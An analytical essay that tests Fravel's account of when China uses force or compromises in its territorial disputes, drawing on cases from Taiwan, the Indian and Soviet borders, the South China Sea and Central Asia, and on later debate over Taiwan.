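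In April 1995 the US secretary of state assured China's foreign minister that giving Lee a visa would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. Both houses of Congress then passed nearly unanimous resolutions in favor of a visa, and the administration granted it in May. In June Lee visited Cornell University, where he had studied, and in his speech he repeatedly referred to "the Republic of China on Taiwan".

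According to Godwin and Miller, Beijing first tried to get the visa withdrawn and warned of grave consequences. When this failed, it recalled its ambassador, postponed talks with Taipei and began military exercises. It fired missiles into the East China Sea in the summer of 1995 and practiced amphibious landings in November. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election, it fired missiles into waters off the island's largest ports. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, one more than Beijing had expected, and Lee won the election.

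The motive fits the pattern well, because Beijing feared a trend that would take unification out of reach. It is less clear whether China's bargaining power fell, as Fravel defines it. The amount of Taiwan's territory that China held had not changed. The F-16s affected the local military balance, but China did not use force when Bush approved the sale. In 1995 Beijing worried most about political developments, which count as decline only because Fravel includes acts that change leaders' expectations.

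This case may also not count as a use of force. Fravel calls it borderline, and Godwin and Miller say that Beijing did not ultimately use military force against Taipei. Without it, eight of the remaining fifteen cases fit the pattern.

### Taiwan crises that passed without force

If American support for Taiwan drives Beijing's sense of decline, a crisis should ease when Washington limits that support. Fravel finds several episodes in which this seems to have happened.

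In early 1962 Chiang began to mobilize for an attack on the mainland, hoping to exploit the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. By late May Chinese leaders believed the threat was real, and in June they sent five divisions to the coast. On June 23 the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that the United States did not intend to support an attack. Washington also dissuaded Chiang, and no fighting followed.

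American support for Taiwan then declined for most of the next two decades. The United States made no major delivery of fighters to the island between 1963 and the mid-1990s. During President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, it pledged to eventually withdraw its forces from Taiwan, and in 1979 it moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing. China did not use force against Taiwan in these years, and after 1979 it emphasized peaceful unification.

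A dispute over arms sales interrupted this improvement in 1981–82, when the United States considered selling Taiwan an advanced fighter, the FX, to replace its aging F-5s. The United States and China settled it with a joint communiqué in August 1982. The United States said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels and that it intended to reduce them gradually. China described peaceful unification as its guiding principle.

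In July 1999 Lee told German television that Taiwan and the mainland had a "special state-to-state relationship", which Beijing took as a claim of independence. Within days the State Department repeated that the United States recognized only one China, and President Clinton said the same to President Jiang Zemin by telephone. Clinton also sent officials to Beijing and Taipei at the end of the month.

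In August 2002 Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of "one country on each side" of the strait. The State Department restated its policy two days later, and a National Security Council spokesperson then said that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage repeated this in Beijing at the end of the month. China responded only with harsh statements.

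The contrast between the quieter episodes and those of 1954 and 1995 supports Fravel. In 1954 and 1995, Washington moved closer to Taiwan while Beijing objected, and in 1995 it did so after promising not to. In the quieter episodes, Washington moved away from Taiwan or refused to follow Taiwan's lead.

Some of these episodes are weaker evidence than others. In 1962 Beijing was preparing to repel an invasion, so the American assurance removed the threat of an attack rather than a reason for preventive force. Fravel also gives no sign that China was preparing to fight over the FX. The 1999 and 2002 cases are more like 1995, because each began with a Taiwanese president asserting the island's separate status.

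Even in 1999, American assurances did not work quickly. Godwin and Miller's chronology shows that Beijing's warnings grew sharper for two months after Clinton's call, until they were sharper than in any other crisis since the Cold War. China's military leaders said the army was ready to crush any attempt to split the country, and a Beijing-controlled Hong Kong newspaper reported orders to mobilize for war. The warnings eased only in mid-September, after Clinton had repeated his assurances to Jiang in person and the United Nations had rejected a proposal to seat Taiwan. That rejection may have mattered as much as the American assurances.

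Godwin and Miller add a 1991 case in which Taiwan's voters seem to have calmed Beijing without American help. The opposition Democratic Progressive Party had adopted a platform calling for a "Republic of Taiwan", and Chinese leaders warned that they would not sit idly by. In December the party lost heavily in the National Assembly elections, and Chinese media presented the result as a rejection of independence.

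### The Indian border

Aksai Chin is a high, nearly empty area in the western sector of the China-India border. When the dispute began in 1953, neither country had troops there. China built a road across the area that linked Xinjiang to Tibet, and Godwin and Miller describe this as the only military transport route into Tibet. India discovered the road in 1958. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, both countries sent troops to the border.

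Over the next two years, China took much more of the empty land than India did. By late 1961, Indian intelligence believed China had set up as many as 21 new posts, giving it control of another 4,600 square kilometers. About 9,000 square kilometers were still unoccupied.

Fravel describes the result as a decline in India's position, and it is hard to see how the same events could also be a decline in China's. If the mere possibility that India would take the land first counts as Chinese decline, then almost any seizure of empty land would fit the theory, although Fravel does expect such races early in a dispute. India was not pressing hard either. According to a declassified CIA study, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru thought a border war would be futile and reckless for India, even with Chinese troops already on the Aksai plain. He wanted to build up India's economy first.

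A better explanation seems to be that China wanted to protect the road and control Tibet after the revolt. This complicates Fravel's larger argument, because he says the same revolt made Beijing more willing to compromise with its neighbors.

The 1962 war with India fits much better. In November 1961 Nehru ordered his army to set up more posts on disputed land, under what became known as the forward policy. According to the CIA study, he was under pressure in parliament and accepted his army leaders' view that outflanking Chinese posts was a safe way to apply pressure. By the summer of 1962, India had built 36 posts in the western sector, some of them behind Chinese positions, and occupied 3,000 square kilometers. It built another 34 in the eastern sector, several of them north of the McMahon Line, which India itself claimed as the boundary.

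Starting in July, China tried and failed to block the new posts. In late August General Lei reported that measures short of fighting would not stop the Indian advance. India then created a new army corps for operations against China and, in early October, refused for the third time to negotiate without preconditions. Mao told an expanded Politburo meeting on October 18 that a counterattack would stabilize the border and allow a peaceful settlement. According to a Chinese diplomat, Mao hoped for ten years of stability. China attacked on October 20.

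China had probably not lost land overall since the race began. Even after India's advance, it likely held more of the western sector than in 1959. Its decline was recent and relative, and its leaders saw it as part of a larger problem. Unrest had broken out in Xinjiang that spring, Chiang was mobilizing on Taiwan, and Zhou Enlai said in June that the Americans, Chiang and the Soviet leadership were all exploiting China's difficulties. Godwin and Miller also think the central issue for Beijing was keeping control of Tibet, rather than the border land itself.

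China declared a ceasefire in November and withdrew. Godwin and Miller say it returned to its prewar positions, while Fravel thinks it may have gained about 1,000 square kilometers. Either way, China gave up most of the territory its army had overrun, which suggests that it attacked mainly to stop India's advance.

China and India fought again in September 1967, when Chinese troops attacked Indian forces at Nathu La, a mountain pass in the central sector. The fighting killed 32 Chinese and 65 Indian soldiers. Since the 1962 war, India had nearly doubled its army and raised ten mountain divisions for its northern borders, and it had just begun to build fences and other defenses at the pass. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao had launched the year before. These facts fit Fravel's argument, but he has little evidence of what Chinese leaders were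 thinking.

The 1986–87 standoff is a useful comparison with 1962 because it involved the same opponent and began similarly. In 1984 India set up a seasonal observation post at Sumdurong Chu, in an area both sides had left empty since the war. It was also moving troops closer to the McMahon Line under Operation Falcon, and border talks had stalled. In 1986 China occupied the post after Indian soldiers had left it for the winter. Each side then moved several divisions into the area, and many feared another war. Tensions fell in June 1987, when India's foreign minister visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to resume talks.

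Fravel attributes the different outcomes in 1962 and 1986 to the size of the threat and China's ability to meet it. In 1962 India had advanced along the entire western sector, but in 1986 it was advancing in only one small area. This time China could match India's deployments, and it faced no serious challenge to its control of Tibet. The comparison suggests that China may respond to a loss of bargaining power with only limited force if it can restore the balance by other means. But several conditions changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them prevented a war.

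### Zhenbao Island in 1969

On March 2, 1969, about 300 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the river that forms part of the border. The local military balance was clearly moving against China. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the Russian Far East and Mongolia over the previous few years and had been patrolling more assertively since 1967. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia to remove a communist government it disliked, which made Beijing more worried about its intentions.

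Godwin and Miller are less sure why China attacked. They think Mao may have wanted to show that Soviet power did not intimidate him, which would be close to Fravel's explanation. He may instead have wanted to prepare the way for better relations with the United States by openly defying Moscow. They note that both could be true. They also think 1969 may be an exception to China's habit of giving clear warnings before risking a major war.

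If China meant the ambush to make Soviet forces more cautious, it had the opposite effect at first. A larger clash followed on March 15, with perhaps 1,000 combined casualties. Soviet bombers later practiced what looked like an attack on a Chinese nuclear facility. The crisis eased when the two premiers met in Beijing that September.

Soviet deployments kept growing in the 1970s, yet China did not use force on this border again. Fravel argues that China's position had stabilized because China moved reserves north and Soviet troops patrolled less aggressively. This is reasonable, but deciding when a decline has ended takes considerable judgment, since a simple count of Soviet troops would have shown the threat still rising.

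### The South China Sea

China suffered a similar setback twice in the Paracel Islands but used force only once. In the 1950s China held the main island of one of the two island groups, and South Vietnam had a garrison in the other, the Crescent Group. In early 1959 South Vietnam arrested Chinese fishermen and evicted them from several small islands there. This weakened China's position, but China didn't have the navy to respond.

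By the early 1970s, interest in offshore oil had made the islands more valuable. The Philippines occupied five features in the Spratly Islands, farther south, in 1970 and 1971. South Vietnam occupied six in August 1973 and then declared eleven Spratly islands part of one of its provinces. China held nothing in the Spratlys and could not yet operate there. It increased its presence in the Paracels, starting that fall with fishing boats around the Crescent Group.

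South Vietnam sent a naval patrol in January 1974 and expelled the fishermen. Both sides then sent reinforcements, and after two days of fighting China controlled all of the Paracels. Fravel doubts that Beijing planned the battle, because it had not moved its ships into position beforehand. Godwin and Miller likewise trace the clash to South Vietnam's moves in the Spratlys the previous September.

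China's use of force in the Paracels fits the pattern only if one treats the Paracels and the Spratlys as closely connected, although Fravel counts them as separate disputes. In 1973, South Vietnam had done little more in the Paracels than survey for oil. China's position had weakened more in the Spratlys, and it compensated by fighting in the Paracels, where it was able to.

China waited until 1988 to use force in the Spratlys. Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines had occupied another fifteen features since 1980, and China still had none. By 1988 its navy could patrol and resupply at that distance. China occupied Fiery Cross Reef in January and five other features over the next three months. On March 14 Chinese and Vietnamese troops both tried to land on Johnson Reef, and Vietnam suffered about 70 casualties in the clash that followed. Liu Huaqing, the admiral who had led the navy's modernization,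 later recalled that China's rivals had taken almost every island and reef that stood above water.

In both disputes, China's bargaining power declined years before it used force, which it did once it had the ships. This is consistent with Fravel's condition that a declining state needs the means to act. But China may also have acted because it was growing stronger at sea, and the two explanations are hard to separate here because both trends were present.

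The evidence about Mischief Reef is thinner. China began building there in 1994, and the Philippines, which also claimed the reef, discovered the structures in January 1995. Vietnam had occupied five more features between 1989 and 1991, and all the claimants were looking for oil, so Beijing may have felt it was falling behind. But Fravel thinks the decision came from bureaucratic politics and the navy's wish for a stronger position in the eastern Spratlys. Godwin and Miller say China used no direct military force, and China and the Philippines agreed on a joint statement about the dispute in August 1995.

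### The Vietnamese hilltops and the missing war of 1979

On February 17, 1979, China invaded northern Vietnam in what it called a limited, punitive attack. Fravel leaves this war out because he thinks Beijing was not fighting for territory. The timing of China's warnings supports him, because they were about the border but grew sharper in response to events elsewhere. Godwin and Miller show that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first hinted at force over the border on November 10, 1978, just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union. It gave what they regard as the decisive warning on December 25, as Vietnam invaded Cambodia, China's ally.

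China and Vietnam had a border dispute, but it covered only 227 square kilometers. According to Godwin and Miller, China's real fear was that an alliance between Vietnam and the Soviet Union would dominate Indochina while Soviet forces threatened China from the north. China could not reach Cambodia directly, so it attacked Vietnam, intending to teach the Soviet Union a lesson as much as Vietnam. Vietnamese forces stayed in Cambodia until 1989.

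Counting this war would bring Fravel's total to seventeen uses of force, five of which do not fit the pattern. There is no sign that China's hold on the disputed border land was weakening enough to explain an invasion.

His reason for excluding it may also apply to the hilltop assaults of 1980, 1981 and 1984, since he says their purpose was similar: to keep up pressure on Hanoi and resist Soviet influence in Southeast Asia. But in those assaults China was seizing disputed land, so they meet his definition of force in a territorial dispute. If they were excluded too because the motive was not territorial, nine of the remaining thirteen cases would fit. If the three assaults and the case he excludes were all counted, nine of seventeen would fit.

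Christensen's version of the argument considers China's wider strategic position, so it can explain these four cases more easily. A Soviet alliance with Vietnam made China more vulnerable even if the border did not change. The attacks on Vietnam are therefore the best evidence in this record that Beijing might use force over a decline that begins outside a territorial dispute. In each case, however, China fought a neighbor whose army was within reach.

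## Was Beijing secure when it compromised?

Beijing turned down requests for border talks from Nepal in 1956, Mongolia in 1957 and 1960, and Pakistan in 1959 and 1961. It agreed to talks with Nepal in 1959 and with the other two in 1962, when it was in serious trouble at home. Reversals like these are the best evidence for Fravel's claim that China compromised when its government was insecure.

| Trouble at home | Neighbors offered a compromise | Beijing's earlier position |
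|---|---|---|
| Tibetan revolt, 1959 | Burma, Nepal, India | Rejected Burma's terms and Nepal's request for talks |
| Famine, then unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Soviet Union | Refused talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan |
| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam | Insisted on settling the whole Soviet border at once |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | Claimed the same land from the Soviet Union |

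At least 13 of the 17 disputes in which China offered a compromise belong to one of these episodes, but the episodes don't fully explain the compromises. The 1991 settlement with the Soviet Union owed a lot to Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1986 accepted China's long-standing demand about where the border should run along the rivers. After Tiananmen, Beijing sped up the talks and stopped insisting on a single deal for the whole border.

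The Cultural Revolution is a bigger problem for Fravel's argument, because China made no compromises during its most chaotic years, from 1966 to 1969. Fravel answers that China's leaders had created the chaos deliberately, so it did not at first threaten them from below, and that the foreign ministry had largely stopped working. Both explanations are plausible, but he needs them only because the episode doesn't fit his argument.

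### Land in exchange for a neighbor's help

Fravel extends the idea of "omnibalancing" to territorial concessions. The political scientist Steven David used the term for his argument that leaders choose allies against whichever threat is most pressing, including threats from inside the country. A government can usually leave a border dispute open without serious harm, but a revolt near the border makes this much more dangerous, because the neighbor can shelter the rebels, supply them or intervene.

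The neighbor can also help by closing its side of the border, expelling or handing over rebels, allowing troops to pursue them, and confirming that it regards the region as part of the other state. If the government instead faces a crisis of legitimacy far from the border, the neighbor can offer trade, diplomatic support and a quiet border so that the government can concentrate on domestic problems. In return, the government gives up some of its claim.

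The more important the land, the greater the internal threat must be to make this exchange worthwhile, so Fravel does not expect domestic trouble to produce concessions over Taiwan. The other claimants to remote islands have little to offer, since they can't do much about unrest in Tibet or Xinjiang.

### Nepal, 1959–61

After China occupied Tibet in 1951, it governed through the Dalai Lama and existing Tibetan institutions. Armed uprisings began among Tibetans in neighboring Sichuan in the mid-1950s and spread. By early 1959, perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside Lhasa, Shigatse and the main highways. The southern border was practically undefended, and Chinese leaders believed India was letting rebels use bases on its side. On August 25, Chinese troops chasing rebels fought Indian troops at Longju.

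The Politburo met two weeks later and agreed to seek a negotiated settlement with India. China approached India's smaller neighbors first. On October 9, Zhou Enlai told a visiting Nepalese minister that China was willing to discuss the border. In January 1960, the Politburo's Standing Committee decided on quick settlements with Nepal and Burma based on "give and take", and by late March Nepal's prime minister had visited Beijing and reached a preliminary agreement.

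Of the 2,476 square kilometers in dispute, China received only about 150, and the two governments separately split Mount Everest in half. Nepal held most of the grazing land and mountain passes. In return, it agreed to regulate movement across the border, expand trade, and allow Chinese troops to conduct limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory. The permission for these operations is unusually concrete evidence of the exchange Fravel describes. The General Staff made the same connection in a May 1960 document that instructed the army to bring stability outside the southwestern border as well as inside it.

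Hetzner notes that the boundary treaty of October 1961 also allowed China to build a road from Lhasa to Kathmandu. This had less to do with the revolt and looks more like an attempt to gain influence in Nepal at India's expense.

Burma is a useful check because Beijing considered many of the same terms twice. Talks stalled in early 1957 when China would not accept Burma's demands about four disputed areas. China accepted many of those demands in January 1960, and Burma later allowed Chinese operations against Nationalist troops who had taken refuge there.

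### Kazakhstan in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, there were demonstrations, bombings, assassinations and armed clashes with the security forces in Xinjiang. The violence was much smaller in scale than the Tibetan revolt, but it came soon after Tiananmen. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Beijing feared that separatists would find support in newly independent Kazakhstan, Xinjiang's largest neighbor.

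China opened border talks with Kazakhstan in 1992, less than a year after the Soviet collapse. The two countries signed a boundary agreement in 1994 and two supplementary ones later in the decade. China received about 530 of the 2,420 square kilometers in dispute, or about 22 percent. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, arrested suspected militants, dissolved political parties and closed newspapers.

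The motive is a little less certain than in Nepal's case. Fravel quotes a leaked document in which the Central Committee told officials to urge neighboring states to restrain separatists on their territory, but it dates from 1996, two years after the main agreement. The unrest also lasted throughout the decade, so almost any settlement in those years would have coincided with it. Still, Kazakhstan was too weak to force concessions from China, and its help against separatists is the most obvious thing Beijing gained.

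### How generous were the settlements?

Fravel gives China's share of the land for 14 of the 15 disputes it settled by compromise. China received less than half in nine, exactly half in three, and more than half in two: the eastern Soviet border (52 percent of the river islands) and the border with Pakistan.

These percentages depend on how much China originally claimed. Its largest concession in Central Asia was to drop most of a claim to 28,000 square kilometers of the Pamir mountains in Tajikistan. China had pressed this claim since the late nineteenth century, but Tajikistan held the land, so China actually gained about 1,000 square kilometers. Giving up a claim is easier than giving up land it held, though China sometimes did that too, as when it transferred 1,942 square kilometers to Pakistan.

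### Why India was different

Between 1960 and 1964, the same weak government settled with six neighbors, reached a partial understanding with the Soviet Union, and went to war with India.

| Neighbor | Able to contest the land by force? | Advancing? | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma and Nepal, 1960 | No | No | Settled |
| India, 1960 | Yes | Clashes, but no campaign | Offered a compromise |
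| North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan, 1962–63 | Mostly no | No | Settled |
| India, 1962 | Yes | Yes, with 70 new posts | Attacked |
| Soviet Union, 1964 | Yes | No | Agreed on the eastern border, but signed nothing |

India appears twice because Beijing at first treated it much like Burma and Nepal. In April 1960 Zhou went to New Delhi and offered to recognize India's position in the eastern sector if India accepted Chinese sovereignty over Aksai Chin in the west. China would have kept 26 percent of the 125,000 square kilometers in dispute, but Prime Minister Nehru refused. *A Battle for ‘Barren Land’* connects Beijing's willingness to compromise with the road across Aksai Chin, which mattered more to China as the Tibetan revolt spread.

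The offer may not have been as new as Fravel suggests. *China's Policy of Conciliation and Reduction and its Impact on Boundary Negotiations* (Hyer 2017) cites Indian records of talks around the end of 1956, more than two years before the revolt peaked. According to these records, Zhou told Nehru that the McMahon Line in the east was unfair to China but that China should accept it as an accomplished fact. Beijing had hinted at its main concession before it was in trouble, but it did not try to negotiate a settlement until 1959.

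The opponent's strength can't explain the war by itself, since India was also strong enough to contest the border in 1960. The Soviet Union was even stronger, and Chinese leaders believed it had encouraged more than 60,000 Kazakhs to flee Xinjiang in 1962. They still negotiated with it, and in 1964 the two sides reached a consensus on the eastern border almost identical to the 1991 agreement. The talks lapsed after Mao complained publicly about land lost to the tsars and after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power.

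India's refusal to compromise doesn't fully explain China's offensive either. China took more empty land after Nehru rejected its offer, but it did not launch the offensive for another two and a half years. By then, India had adopted its forward policy of setting up posts on disputed land. This supports the view that China fights when an opponent is pressing its claim. But no weak neighbor was advancing in these years, so we can't tell from this comparison whether China would have fought one.

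Mao also turned against the moderate foreign policy in the late summer of 1962. Hyer quotes the historian Roderick MacFarquhar's judgment that without this turn, Mao's colleagues would "probably not" have chosen war. MacFarquhar may be right about the war with India, but China still signed border agreements with Mongolia that December and with Pakistan and Afghanistan in 1963.

Insecurity at home seems to have pushed Beijing toward both compromise and force. Zhou believed India wanted Tibet as a buffer state under its influence, which gave him a reason to offer a settlement while one was still possible. But when Indian troops advanced just as China was finishing its campaign to pacify Tibet, the same belief gave Beijing reason to see India's posts as more dangerous than they were.

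### Trouble at home or enemies abroad?

Wolf and Fravel (2006), in *Structural Sources of China's Territorial Compromise*, debated Albert Wolf's structural objection to this argument. Wolf argued that China compromised because of its position among other states, not its domestic politics, and that Beijing gave up land to win friends against more dangerous enemies.

Hyer makes a detailed case of this kind for the early 1960s. After the Great Leap Forward, Wang Jiaxiang, the head of the Party's International Liaison Department, promoted a policy known as "three conciliations and one reduction". Under this policy, China would ease tensions with the Soviet Union, the United States and neighbors such as India, and reduce its support for revolutionary movements abroad. Hyer thinks Beijing wanted to surround itself with friendly states. It worried, for example, that growing American involvement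 in Laos would pressure Burma to abandon its neutrality.

Chinese officials said similar things at the time. In April 1960, Foreign Minister Chen Yi told an Indian minister that China's relations with the United States and Japan were tense, and that it would be stupid to create tension with India too. He had good reason to cite those rivals, since he would not have wanted to admit to an Indian minister that China was struggling to control Tibet. But the worry about facing enemies on two sides was probably real.

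Fravel had already answered a version of the structural argument in his 2005 article, mostly by comparing dates. China made its offers to Burma, Nepal and India before the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960 and gave India military aid in 1961. When relations with Moscow worsened in 1960, Beijing still refused to talk to Mongolia. It agreed to talks in 1962, after a fairly stable year in Soviet relations but during the domestic crisis. Its choice of partners was also odd if it was trying to isolate Moscow. Pakistan belonged to an American-led alliance, North Korea was already on China's side, and Beijing was negotiating with the Soviet Union itself.

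He makes a similar argument about the 1990s. China and the Soviet Union drafted their border agreement in 1990, before the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only superpower. China had also signed all but one of its Central Asian agreements before American forces arrived in strength in late 2001.

These dates are strong evidence against the idea that China compromised to balance against the Soviet Union. They are weaker evidence against Hyer, who also stresses the United States and India. Yet Beijing regarded the United States as its main enemy throughout the 1950s without settling its borders, and the 1959 clash with India grew out of the Tibetan revolt. Domestic trouble therefore explains the timing better than foreign threats do, though enemies abroad made that trouble more dangerous.

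Neither Hyer nor Fravel describes a government that compromised because it felt secure, so their accounts are closer than the debate suggests. Hyer says that the conciliatory policy came from a sense of weakness, and he includes the economic collapse among its causes. Fravel cites a January 1962 letter, taken from a chronicle of Wang's life, in which three foreign policy advisers linked economic recovery with relaxing tensions abroad.

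A different structural explanation starts from China's strength. Li, in *Applying offensive realism to the rise of China*, argues that a rising power that can't yet dominate its region will try to keep outside powers away, rewarding neighbors that accommodate it and punishing those that don't. This fits the contrast between Nepal and India in 1962 quite well, but it is harder to reconcile with the 1950s, when Nepal was just as willing to talk and Beijing gave it nothing.

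### What counts as delay

Fravel's evidence also depends on how he divides up a state's choices. Taffer, in *State strategy in territorial conflict*, objects that Fravel treats delay, cooperation and escalation as alternatives, when a state can use force to delay. China's withdrawal in 1962 left its dispute with India open and its claim intact, and the missile tests of 1995–96 were not meant to seize part of Taiwan or impose a settlement. Taffer accepts that Fravel's categories are suitable for testing theories but thinks they obscure a state's aims in a particular dispute.

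This doesn't affect the evidence on compromise much, because an offer to divide land is easy to tell apart from both force and inaction. Taffer's other complaint, that Fravel defines cooperation too narrowly compared with the other two strategies, matters more. For example, Fravel doesn't count China's 2002 declaration with Southeast Asian states on conduct in the South China Sea as a compromise, because it didn't address sovereignty. It was still cooperation, in a kind of dispute where Fravel expects domestic trouble to have little effect. His finding therefore concerns concessions of territory, and Beijing may have other reasons for agreeing to keep a dispute quiet.

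The causes of delay are also less well understood than those of force or compromise. Fravel makes this point himself about the Senkakus, where China and Japan have both put off a settlement. He finds the absence of armed conflict there remarkable.

### Strong on the border, weak at home

It is still fair to call China's military position secure in most of its frontier disputes, but not at sea, where it had trouble projecting power and rivals were more likely to see a concession as a sign of weakness.

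Even on land, where China had a large army, its borders could be poorly guarded. In 1962 it had only eight frontier defense stations on Xinjiang's border, with 110 soldiers between them. China could have defeated most of its neighbors in a war, but it needed their help to stop people from crossing the border.

If Beijing were confident both at home and on the border, it would lack the main motive for compromise that Fravel found, though it might have others. He can't link three of China's compromises to domestic trouble. Two date from the 1950s, when China wanted to avoid further clashes with Burma and to help North Vietnam. The third, and the only one from the period of China's rise, is the even division with Russia in 2004 of two river islands covering just 408 square kilometers, which he attributes to a wish for closer ties.

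Fravel predicted in 2005 that stronger state control of the frontier would make China less likely to respond to domestic trouble with concessions to India and Bhutan. The lack of a settlement with India so far fits that prediction. Fravel's *China and the border dispute with India from 1962 to 2020* finds the two countries apparently no closer to agreement than when they resumed talks in 1981. India's own position is part of the reason they haven't settled, so this is only modest support for his argument.

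It also doesn't follow that other governments could get concessions by adding to Beijing's troubles. The neighbors that got good terms could help Beijing with a problem inside China, while India kept advancing during such a problem and China went to war with it. MIT Political Science's *Taylor Fravel quotation from piece in Foreign Affairs* gives Fravel's own later warning that more pressure on China could backfire, because Beijing might become more aggressive to show its resolve despite its difficulties at home.

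## Do other explanations fit the record as well?

Decline explains nine of China's sixteen uses of force, but other explanations could account for some of those nine and some of the other seven. China might have fought because it saw a chance to win, because it wanted a reputation for toughness, or because its leaders wanted to rally the public. Fravel accepts two of these explanations for particular cases, so his conclusion that none of them is convincing is too strong.

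### Opportunity and growing strength

The simplest alternative is that states use force when they are strong enough to get what they want. Sometimes the advantage is temporary, as when an opponent is busy with another war. Offensive realists expect, more broadly, that any state with a large military advantage will exploit it. In 2006, a US congressional commission similarly warned that China might use a more advanced military to settle its territorial claims.

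The opportunity explanation looks most plausible in the South China Sea, where China used force three times, each time after its opponent had lost some of a protector's support. American troops left South Vietnam in March 1973, less than a year before the battle for the Paracels. By the time China used force against Vietnam in 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to repair relations with Beijing, so Vietnam could count on less Soviet help. The US Navy left its base at Subic Bay in the Philippines in 1992, two years before China occupied Mischief Reef.

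Fravel thinks windows of opportunity matter only where China faced a clearly stronger adversary, which he limits to the Soviet Union and American-backed Taiwan. This seems too narrow, since a weaker opponent also becomes more exposed when its ally leaves. But he has good evidence that such windows don't explain China's behavior in those two disputes. China ambushed Soviet troops in 1969 while the Soviet forces nearby were growing. It did not become more belligerent toward Taiwan when the Iraq War tied down American forces after 2003. The Vietnam War was an even bigger distraction in the late 1960s, and by Fravel's count China did not use force against Taiwan then either.

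Offensive realism fits the record less well, since China made concessions to neighbors as weak as Burma and Kazakhstan. China also fought a nuclear superpower on Zhenbao, a small river island, which weakens the reply an offensive realist could make that remote border land wasn't worth a war.

Opportunity explains the expansion in Aksai Chin better than decline does, because India could not stop China from taking most of the empty land.

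### Motive and capability

Decline and opportunity are hard to tell apart as explanations for China's use of force in the Paracels in 1974 and the Spratlys in 1988, because in both cases rivals were strengthening their positions and China had recently acquired a navy able to respond. The two explanations are easier to tell apart in disputes where only one of these conditions was present, or where China's military position was getting worse.

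| Dispute | Was a rival gaining? | Could China use force there? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracels, 1959 | Yes | No | No |
| Spratlys, 1970–73 | Yes | No | No |
| Paracels, 1974 | Yes, mostly in the Spratlys | Yes, with a limited navy | Yes |
| Spratlys, 1988 | Yes | Yes, for the first time | Yes |
| Spratlys, 2000–05 | Very little | Yes, and more easily each year | No |
| Kazakhstan border, 1990s | No | Yes | No |
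| Jinmen, 1954 and 1958 | Yes | Yes, but the balance was worsening | Yes |
| Soviet border, 1969 | Yes | Yes, but the balance was worsening | Yes |

In these disputes, China fought only when a rival was gaining and China had the means to respond. The Jinmen and Soviet cases also show that China needed only enough force to achieve a limited aim, even if it wasn't getting stronger. Decline therefore seems to have given China the motive to fight, while capability determined whether it could.

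China has tended to use force when its bargaining power was declining, but it took land in Aksai Chin and on the Vietnamese border without a clear decline beforehand. Another possible explanation for the quiet in the Spratlys after 2000 is that China wanted better relations with Southeast Asian states. It signed the 2002 declaration on conduct and joined their Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in 2003. In Fravel's reading, these agreements committed China not to occupy more features or use force against the other signatories.

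Capability also matters a great deal for timing. The Philippines first occupied features in the Spratlys in 1970, and China did not respond there with force until 1988. An analyst who looked only at decline would have expected a fight almost two decades too early. The analyst might have predicted the 1988 clash from the navy's strength alone, but would then have expected more fighting as the fleet grew.

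### Confidence about Taiwan

Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, argues that capability now matters more than it did. In *The Taiwan Temptation* (Foreign Affairs, 2021), she wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would probably consider invading Taiwan only if he was confident of success, unless Taiwan or the United States first changed the status quo. She thought this confidence was growing. Reforms had prepared China's armed forces for joint operations, and recent American war games suggested that the United States would probably lose a war over Taiwan. She believed China could already carry out missile strikes, a blockade, and attacks on nearby American forces, although a successful landing was far from guaranteed. She also stressed that Chinese leaders' beliefs about their chances would matter more than their actual chances.

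In *Strait of Emergency?*, a reply to her critics, Mastro said that in the past Beijing would have used force only to prevent Taiwan from declaring independence. So she accepts something close to Fravel's pattern for the past but argues that it no longer holds. Fravel's record can't refute this, because it covers no period in which China was able to conquer Taiwan.

Her evidence about Xi's thinking is weaker than her evidence about China's forces. It includes conversations with Chinese analysts and officials, articles by retired officers, and a survey by a state-run newspaper in which 70 percent of mainlanders strongly supported using force. These sources show that people in China discussed invasion more openly, but they don't show that Xi was confident it would succeed.

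Declining bargaining power explains some of this evidence just as well. Retired officers said taking Taiwan would become harder the longer China waited. Beijing had reason to agree, since only 6 percent of people in Taiwan favored unification in a September 2020 poll. If Chinese leaders are losing hope of peaceful unification while gaining confidence in their army, the danger is greater than from growing strength alone, because they have both a motive and the means for a much larger use of force than any in Fravel's record.

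Mastro and her critics also disagree about whether China can afford to wait. Kharis Templeman argued that if Beijing believes the United States is declining, it has every reason to be patient. This follows from the logic of preventive war. Mastro answered that Chinese strategists fear a declining United States might make a dangerous last effort to keep its position. But she also thought an invasion was unlikely within four years, largely because China would benefit from more time to prepare, which is also a reason to wait.

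Pottinger and Turpin's *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024) puts even more weight on confidence. It draws on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who studied wars from the seventeenth century on and found that leaders usually began them expecting to win quickly. In 1914, for example, leaders on both sides expected victory within months. Pottinger and Turpin think a preventive motive is less credible when the attacker is already far stronger than its target and has little to fear from it. Taiwan's defense budget is about a tenth of China's.

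This objection applies to a war fought for fear of a later attack, but not to Fravel's version, in which Beijing fears losing its claim to Taiwan whether or not Taiwan could ever threaten the mainland. Pottinger and Turpin also say that China worries more about American alliances now than it did when it was weak, which they take as a sign of ambition. The 1954 crisis is evidence against this, since Mao shelled Jinmen largely to prevent such an alliance. They do acknowledge that fear of long-term national decline influenced some leaders in 1914, and a government can have that fear and still expect to win a war now.

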